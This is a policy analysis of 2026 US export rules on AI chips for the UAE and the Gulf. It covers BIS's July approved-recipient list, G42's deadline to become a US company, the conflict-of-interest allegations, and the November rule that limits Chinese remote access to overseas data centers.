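Lawyers disagreed about how to describe the change. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, call it a "meaningful liberalization". Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* argues that BIS widened license exceptions rather than removing license requirements. The second description fits the rule's non-chip goods. Approved recipients can get military items, some satellites, and equipment for the oil, water and nuclear industries under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which carries conditions and record-keeping duties. For chips,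 they need neither a license nor a license exception, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out. Microsoft may therefore face more export paperwork for a thermal security camera at its Abu Dhabi data center than for the data center's chips.

Some benefits apply to the whole country. Since July, American companies have been able to use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology export controls at a defense fair in the UAE. BIS also lifted several restrictions on American support for the country's drone and missile programs.

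Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) says no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. That is true of Country Group A:5, but Israel is in A:6, which gives it easier access to AI chips because buyers in Israel don't have to be on an approved list.

### Who is on the list

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | End date |
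|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | License, with a promise of favorable review | No | None |
| Other companies | License | No | None |

The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned companies, contractors and organizations that receive government grants. This is a big exclusion in Abu Dhabi, where the state owns much of the economy.

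The American companies got better terms than G42. Their approval has no end date, and BIS extended it to their subsidiaries automatically. G42's entry names only the holding company and G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has an entry of its own. Khazna isn't listed, but this probably doesn't matter as long as G42 or an American company takes delivery of the chips and Khazna only provides the building.

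Some American companies with Gulf business are also not among the named recipients. Cerebras plans to build a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi, according to Senate Banking Democrats. It would need a license to install and run its own machines there, but not to sell them to G42 for G42's own use.

Approved companies must also follow the separate rules on dangerous uses and users. They still need a license to pass chips to a firm on the Entity List or to use them for a banned military purpose.

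### Three orders

Suppose the UAE's health ministry orders 500 GB300s for a data center it runs itself. The chips are in a controlled category, so shipping them to the UAE would normally require a license. But the ministry is both the consignee and the only end user, and it is a government agency, so the exemption applies. The seller checks the rules on uses and users, then ships. If the ministry hired the state telecommunications company e& to take delivery and run the servers, the seller would need a license.

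G42 could order 100,000 GB300s for Stargate UAE on the same basis, because G42 and OpenAI, which will help operate the site, are approved. G42 wouldn't have to show BIS a purchase order or stay within the 35,000-chip limit of its 2025 license. Chips ordered before 6 April 2027 but shipped later would need a license if the approval had lapsed, because BIS made no allowance for them. G42 also couldn't resell any of the GB300s to an unapproved Emirati company, since that would be an in-country transfer.

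The July rule would not help a private Emirati bank that wanted 500 chips in its own server room. The bank could apply for a license, ask BIS to add it to the list, or rent computing from Core42. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* warns that the headlines suggested broader access than the rule provides. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule did not stop foreign customers from renting chips in the UAE over a network. BIS restricted this for Chinese companies in November.

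The test for chips doesn't cover who pays for them, so an investor not named in the rule could apparently finance G42's order without affecting the exemption, as long as it neither received nor used the chips.

### MGX and the 30-day route

BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. This statement is in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself, and it doesn't exempt MGX's suppliers from applying. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can still object, and BIS can attach conditions. But an official who wanted to refuse MGX would have to argue against a published policy. BIS didn't explain why it treated MGX differently from both G42 and other Emirati investors. Since MGX mostly invests in data centers that others run, it may rarely need a license in its own name.

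Any other company in the UAE, including an American one, can ask BIS for approval. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant and, if the Secretary approves, start adding the company to the list. The decision depends on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so.

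An ordinary license can take 90 days or more, and an agency that objects can escalate the dispute as far as the president. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal role in the new route, although the approval can cover military items and nuclear equipment. Approval is also far more valuable than a license because it covers every future order until BIS changes the list, whereas a license covers one order and BIS can review the buyer again at the next.

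Examining a company thoroughly once makes more sense than repeating the work for each shipment, but 30 days is a short time to do it. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether G42 could be trusted with American technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Gannon ultimately helped the UAE address Washington's concerns about China. Few applicants will have G42's history, but a company with complicated ownership could easily take more than a month to investigate.

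### The deadline of 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 have 270 days from 10 July to become US companies. In the introduction to the rule, BIS says that if they fail, they must apply through the 30-day route to keep their approval. The regulation itself doesn't mention ownership. It ends both approvals on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 could therefore become a US company and still need BIS to act before that date. BIS could also extend the approval if the sale was late or never happened.

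This makes the deadline less threatening than it looks, but it is still awkward for a company that is building data centers. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus took about 19 months to build, more than twice as long as the approval lasts. G42 could rush to import chips before April, but it would have few places to put them. The 200 MW that Khazna finished in December holds roughly 65,000 to 100,000 chips. At the price implied by Humain's loan, buying another 100,000 to store would tie up about $3.6 billion in hardware that loses value every month.

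Stargate UAE could probably continue even if G42 lost its approval. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no end date, and the two companies could take delivery of the chips themselves while G42 provided the buildings. The deadline is therefore a much greater threat to G42's ambition to own chips than to the campus.

### What would make G42 a US company

BIS didn't define "U.S. company", and the possible definitions would lead to very different outcomes. If the definition is based on legal registration, G42's shareholders could set up a parent company in Delaware and transfer their shares to it. The parent would be subject to American courts and to the export rules that apply to US persons, but Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control. The definition could instead be based on the location of the headquarters. BIS already uses this to decide which companies count as Chinese, and it describes the eight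 American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered".

Majority American ownership would be a bigger change. Emirati officials have indicated that US investors will own most of G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Just Security expects this to give the US government greater oversight of the company. The amount of oversight would depend on who the investors are. A single American technology company with 51 percent could appoint managers and inspect customer records, while a group of financial funds with the same total might leave the current managers in charge, especially if Sheikh Tahnoon's shares carried extra votes.

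On 4 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to create a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential talks. On 2 September, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was exploring ways to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according to Century's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. There have been no public reports of a sale since.

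G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, but BIS evidently didn't think minority stakes were enough. TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing. This is overstated, since BIS can remove an American company from the list too, but it would be much harder politically to cut off a majority owner such as Microsoft or Oracle.

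A sale would partly defeat Abu Dhabi's aim of owning computing power through national companies. The government could still buy chips for its own agencies, because their approval doesn't expire. The sale also wouldn't move any chips. American owners would have more say over G42's customers, but the data centers would remain under Emirati law and depend on Emirati electricity.

### The reasons BIS gave

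Most of BIS's reasons for the rule concerned the US military and commercial relationship with the UAE, and only some concerned chips. BIS cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It also cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

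The war explains the timing better than the other reasons. Abu Dhabi had promised the investment a year earlier and had wanted easier access to chips for much longer. After the campaign began, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials went directly to the White House, according to The Jerusalem Post. They pointed to India, which had received better trade terms after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. The comparison only partly supports the UAE's case. When the US put India in the same export group, A:5, in 2018, India had already joined three of the four main export control regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods. The UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of them, according to the Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026).

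BIS also cited trade and investment, valuing Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The White House had put the figure at $35 billion for 2023, so BIS was probably also counting shares and bonds, or money that the UAE had only pledged.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) praised the UAE's export control system and noted that BIS has an export control officer in the country. It also said that the UAE is committed to preventing diversion and had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

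### What Washington gave up and what it received

G42's 2025 license let Washington limit the number of chips, require reports and restrict Chinese customers. The July rule imposes none of these conditions on approved recipients. Just Security writes that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It says control over computing power may be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets and calls it odd that such a transactional administration asked for so little.

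The conditions had also been tested only briefly. The first advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, so G42 had run them under license for about two months when BIS removed the requirement. A longer trial would have given both governments better evidence of whether G42's monitoring worked.

The Emirati answer relies heavily on that monitoring. An Emirati official writes in the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* that it gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over the chips. If so, it could catch problems after delivery that a license application, which describes the buyer's plans, never would. But *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who praised the system in Congress, called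 it a model "on a voluntary basis". The July rule does not require G42 to keep it running, and BIS's main response to a failure would be to take G42 off the list.

Talal Al Kaissi, who now runs Core42, told an American audience in July that the new status would strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary was inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The security claim has some merit, because G42 has more to lose than it did under a license for 35,000 chips, which should make it more careful about its customers. That incentive is weaker if G42 expects a breach to go undiscovered.

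BIS can still inspect chips through its officer in the UAE. Il Foglio describes the change as a move from approval in advance to checks on users and sites afterward. Those checks need staff, but the officer is also responsible for American goods passing through one of the world's busiest trading hubs and will have little time to monitor thousands of cloud accounts.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip exports under President Biden, has a different objection. In a post that Il Foglio quotes, he says the decision worsens the chip shortage and slows American AI development. His objection applies mainly to chips that G42 uses for its own customers. If Microsoft puts 50,000 chips in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, it still has them, but if G42 buys them, an American company may have to wait. The matching investments don't solve this problem, because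 they pay for American buildings and power while the shortage is in chip manufacturing.

The investment promise dates from May 2025, and Commerce gave up its means of enforcing it when it dropped the license requirement. TNW reports that the UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg in July that the country was ahead of schedule on its wider $1.4 trillion pledge. A public list of projects and the amounts paid so far would let others check.

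The plan to make G42 American is the new thing Washington received. The US will have gained more than it could easily have obtained through license conditions if an American company ends up controlling G42's customer records and operations, but little if G42 only registers a new parent company in Delaware. BIS gave G42 access to the chips before settling which outcome the US would get, although the April deadline preserves some pressure.

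BIS could also shorten the list as suddenly as it created it, because export rules are exempt from the usual US requirements for public comment and a delay before taking effect. Just Security says the decision could be vulnerable under a new administration.

### Warnings from Commerce Department staff

Career staff at the Commerce Department, which issued the rule, had warned of security risks, and the administration ignored them, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 5 August asking for any analysis the department had done of diversion through the UAE and Chinese access to G42's chips. She also asked whether the Departments of Defense, Energy and State had taken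 part.

Warren's letter stresses that the UAE has long been a hub for illegal shipments to China and the rest of the Middle East, and that it hasn't tried to join the export control regimes. These are serious objections to loosening controls on drone parts and other small goods, which traders can easily ship onward, but they matter less for AI chips. The regimes' common lists don't cover AI chips as US rules do, so membership alone wouldn't oblige the UAE to control them.

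The letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US intelligence intercepted communications showing that China wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. This is evidence of China's intentions, but it doesn't show that G42 agreed to help. It also suggests that Chinese intelligence would consider G42's data centers worth targeting.

### The Trump family's crypto company

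Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, which Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons had launched in 2024. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that at least $187 million went to Trump family companies up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family. A letter from Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office notes that the public learned of the stake only a year later. By then the US had agreed to the 2025 framework and approved G42's first chips.

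MGX gave World Liberty more business in May 2025 when it used the company's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty promises to exchange USD1 for dollars. The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited by Senate Banking Democrats.

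Warren called the rule part of a "corrupt deal" the day BIS announced it (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). She said Trump had personally made $263 million from the sale of the stake, and she asked Lutnick to testify.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Helberg rejected the accusation at a hearing in February, before the July rule. He said it assumes that the UAE got technology it couldn't otherwise have had, when the administration wants to export American chips anyway. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. TNW notes that no authority has found that anyone acted improperly.

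The timing and size of G42's license don't fit neatly with the idea that the payments simply bought chip access. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for a license, and then got no more chips than Humain, which had made no comparable investment. But the comparison with Humain can't be used to defend the July rule, which gave the UAE an upgrade and Saudi Arabia none. The UAE's part in the war is a plausible reason for that difference, and would probably have earned it some reward under another president.

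Another administration might have rewarded the UAE's help against Iran with better access to military equipment while keeping the conditions on G42's chips, because that help doesn't make a data center more secure against Chinese customers. The records Warren requested could show whether officials considered that option and, if so, why they rejected it.

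## The November 2026 rule on Chinese use of overseas data centers

The July rule let G42 and eight American companies bring AI chips into the UAE without a license, and it didn't stop them from renting those chips to Chinese customers. A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely closes that gap in the Gulf and elsewhere abroad. Data center operators now need a license to provide more computing power than that of about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. G42's exemption doesn't cover this requirement. Enforcement will be difficult because usually only the operator can see who is using the chips.

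### Renting chips instead of buying them

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border or change hands. A chip in a Malaysian data center does neither when an engineer in Beijing logs in to use it. The engineer sends code and data over the internet and gets the results back as a file. A finished model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 takes about two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Training data can be harder to send, but people can carry it. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train models on about 300 rented servers.

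In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power through a cloud service wasn't subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As a result, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

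For a year, the rules on purchases were also in some doubt. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule merged that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, sellers could argue that they no longer needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

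BIS rejected that reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity created by the Diffusion Rule's rollback. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in the meantime. The guidance also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

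The guidance made little difference in the Gulf, where every buyer already needed a license because the Gulf states were in Country Group D:4. It also didn't cover rentals, so a Chinese company in Dubai that couldn't import an H100 without a license could still rent one that somebody else owned.

### What is known about the Gulf

The best-known rental cases come from Southeast Asia. The November rule lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It lists no Gulf state, but this is weak evidence that the risk there is low. Exports to five of the six Gulf states already needed licenses, so BIS had no reason to add them, and Washington had just given the sixth a more favorable status.

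Most reports about the Gulf concern smuggling and technology leaks. In January 2025 a source told Reuters that organized smugglers were sending AI chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. The Financial Times' account of G42 technology reaching Huawei is more serious, but it concerns events in 2022, before G42 said it had cut ties with Chinese suppliers. Neither report describes a Chinese company renting large numbers of chips in a Gulf data center.

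Such a rental could easily have gone unnoticed, because it was legal unless an export license prohibited it. Microsoft's 2024 license barred the company from training models for customers in embargoed countries, and the Emirati licenses of 2025 restricted Chinese remote access. Those restrictions lapsed for approved recipients in July. For the next four months, no general US export rule prevented G42 from renting 10,000 chips to a Chinese AI lab. The remaining safeguards were G42's contract with Microsoft, which seems to cover only their joint work, and its own voluntary monitoring.

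### The limit in chips

The new rule controls chips by their intended use rather than treating remote access to them as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license from anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that a data center will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used.

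Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In individual chips, that comes to:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Vera Rubin | At least 138,000 | At most 87 |

Two hundred GB300s fit in three racks and draw about 400 kW. The first phase of Stargate UAE has 500 times as much power. Because the threshold is measured in total processing performance (TPP), it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster.

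A Chinese company can still do a lot within the limit. It would take 760 H100s about four years to repeat Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, but not all training runs are so large. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At the same speed, 760 H100s could do that in five months. V3 is now old, but the limit also leaves plenty of room to adapt a published model or serve one to customers. Microsoft's 2024 license was stricter, since it barred training for embargoed customers altogether.

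Operators will probably have to add up the use of all their Chinese customers. The rule's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, and Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups using 80 H100s each would put a data center over the limit.

### Linked sites and changes of use

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This matters for Abu Dhabi if it replaces its single 5 GW campus with a network of smaller sites, as Reuters' sources expected. A Chinese customer with 100 GB300s at each of three linked sites would exceed the limit even though no single site did.

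The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve D:5 customers separate from the rest. A Gulf operator that did this would use its chips somewhat less efficiently, because it could no longer move work to any chip that was free.

The control also applies after delivery. Suppose Core42 imports 10,000 GB300s for Emirati customers and later rents 150 of them to a Chinese carmaker. It needs no license, because 150 chips come to only 9 million TPP. If the carmaker then asks for 60 more, the total rises to 12.6 million and Core42 needs a license before it agrees, even though the chips stay in the same building and Nvidia may know nothing about the carmaker. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer is responsible, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

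Putting the chips inside foreign-made equipment doesn't avoid the new control either. US rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content, but this control has no such exemption.

### Existing customers and exceptions

Operators that were over the limit before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule requires them to "obtain" the license by then, not just apply, and BIS's ordinary review can take 90 days by itself. An operator that spent a month working out who owned its customers could miss the deadline even if BIS kept to its own schedule.

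A license is possible in principle, since BIS will decide applications case by case. It takes the same approach to sales in China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. It would be hard to justify letting a Chinese company buy H200s for a data center in Shanghai but not rent them in Riyadh, where US officials might be able to inspect the site. This argument doesn't apply to GB300s, which are far above that limit.

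The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to Chinese shopping and social media companies, which use recommender systems heavily, and to data center operators that want these companies as tenants.

It will also be difficult to police. The same GPUs can train a recommender or a language model, and many newer recommenders have similar designs to language models. To tell them apart, an operator has to inspect the customer's software closely, which customers have good commercial reasons to object to, or rely on patterns of network and memory use.

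### How the rule applies to each Gulf state

The November rule gives a firmer legal basis to an existing requirement for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. It restores the license requirement for Country Group D:4, where all five remain, so their buyers face the same application process as before. They also face a new restriction on whom they can serve once the chips arrive.

American companies now have an incentive to build in Malaysia instead of Saudi Arabia. The new country-based license requirement for Malaysia and the other four named countries doesn't apply to US-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Amazon can therefore put chips in its own Malaysian data center without a license, but it needs a license for a data center in Riyadh. BIS created this exemption in the same rule in which it called Malaysia a diversion risk, while Saudi Arabia's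 place in Country Group D:4 dates from missile concerns unrelated to data centers. Saudi negotiators could reasonably ask for the same exemption, which would help the Amazon and xAI projects without loosening controls on Humain.

Judging by the text of the July rule, G42's exemption doesn't protect the UAE company from the new control. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that being on the approved list "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of the regulations, which deal with dangerous uses and users. The new control is section 744.24, and it applies to data centers "wherever located". It therefore covers G42 and Core42, as well as Microsoft, OpenAI and the Emirati government's agencies. They can still import as many chips as they like for customers the control doesn't cover.

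The position of Emirati companies outside the approved list is less clear. The July rule relied on the worldwide license requirement to control their access to the most powerful chips, and the November rule repealed that requirement along with most of the Diffusion Rule. Nothing in BIS's stated aims suggests that it meant to lift controls on these companies, but a seller would need to check the amended wording to know whether the controls still apply.

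The November rule would make it easier for Chinese cloud companies in the Gulf to rent chips than to install their own. Alibaba needs a license to install even one H100 in its Dubai data centers, because the 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers applies to any quantity. Under the November rule, it could rent several hundred from Core42 without a license.

Besides China, group D:5 includes Iraq, Lebanon and Russia, and companies from all three do business in Dubai. A Lebanese bank is unlikely to need 200 GB300s, but its use would count toward the total, and the operator would have to know that the bank was Lebanese.

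Gulf operators could also lose customers because of the rule. Humain has few outside tenants, and Chinese AI labs short of chips would have been an obvious market for its planned data centers. The labs' demand seems real. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centers.

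### Finding the real customer

The November rule requires data centers, chip sellers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. Law firms had expected this. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) said data center companies were expected to maintain national security safeguards in exchange for access to controlled technology.

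An operator first has to identify the company that signed the contract and trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. It then has to ask whether the customer will resell the computing power, since the rule covers indirect access, and repeat the ownership check for the buyers. Finally, it has to add up what all D:5 customers are using and update the total as orders change.

Tracing ownership is likely to be the hardest part. A Chinese lab could rent through a company in one of Dubai's free zones, with a local lawyer or a friend as the registered owner. The UAE has improved its company records, but from 2022 to 2024 it was on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, partly because it was weak at identifying companies' real owners. Even when nobody is hiding anything, an operator may struggle to decide where a start-up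 is based if its Chinese founders move the headquarters to Abu Dhabi but keep most of their engineers in Shenzhen.

The size of the threshold makes investigating customers more manageable. If the first phase of Stargate UAE held 100,000 GB300s, at most 500 customers could use 200 or more chips each, few enough for investigators to look into every one. A lab might try to stay under the threshold by renting 150 chips through each of ten front companies, but training one model on all of them would require fast connections between supposedly unrelated accounts, which the operator would notice. Splitting up inference is much easier, because each company could run its own copy of the model.

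Location checks help little here, because a rented chip is still in the building where it is supposed to be. Inspections also help little unless inspectors can see bills, account records and usage logs. G42's voluntary monitoring system might provide some of that information. The reporting requirement in the November rule's introduction covers chips for American companies in the five named countries, not G42's customer list.

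BIS is also short of staff, in the UAE and elsewhere. According to the Center for a New American Security, a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS must now also process license applications from data centers around the world, many of them due within the same 90 days. It will probably rely on tips from competitors, former employees and intelligence agencies, and investigate violations after they happen.

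Threatening foreign governments may do more to enforce the rule than inspections. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower place in the export control system. The UAE has the most to lose among the Gulf states because it has only just reached Country Group A:5. Its government has a strong incentive to make sure G42 follows the rule, but also a reason to keep quiet about a breach nobody else has noticed.

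### The chip bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want controls that BIS can't waive. Hancock reported on 18 November that they were using the crisis at Nvidia to push three bills for inclusion in the annual defense authorization act, which Congress passes almost every year and which therefore attracts unrelated measures:

- The Chip Security Act, besides requiring location checks on exported chips, would make exporters tell BIS about signs of diversion.
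- The AI Overwatch Act would let congressional committees review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as they can with arms sales.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the defense act. By 3 December Congress was still considering them, and lawmakers were looking for President Trump's approval, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

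The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf most directly, because it covers chips wherever they go. It would turn part of G42's voluntary monitoring into a legal requirement, and Humain and the smaller Gulf buyers would have to accept the same checks. But it would do little about remote use. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. If it became law, BIS would no longer have to regulate rentals through the use of the hardware.

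Congress has limited direct power because the executive branch issues export licenses, according to a specialist quoted by Hancock. That is true of individual decisions, but a statute can change what the executive branch may approve. The prospect of such a statute may also have influenced the November rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS released the rule amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration was handling chip diversion.

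### Objections to the rule

Industry lawyers have focused on what BIS says about the past. BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, and Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese remote users contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think their rentals were lawful. If BIS now treats those rentals as suspect, operators will be less willing to trust its advice, including the informal assurances that Gulf buyers often need. BIS would presumably answer that cloud computing in 2009 had little to do with training advanced AI models. That is fair, but it is a better reason to change the rule than to reinterpret it.

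The other main targets for comment are the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address both before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027. The rule took effect before anyone could comment, so operators must comply with definitions that BIS may still revise.

The rule also affects chip design. When a factory makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS hasn't approved, BIS presumes that the processor is a controlled AI chip for data centers. The factory or packaging company can try to prove otherwise, but the November rule removes some ways of doing so, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. BIS says the change targets designers in places where AI chips require a license. That could include a Saudi start-up that designs a chip for phones or cars, which might now find it harder to get TSMC to make it.

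The way the administration wrote the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has long experience of tracing hidden ownership for financial sanctions, so its involvement could be useful. But BIS staff will have to answer operators' questions and decide their applications, and they may be less sure what the drafters intended.
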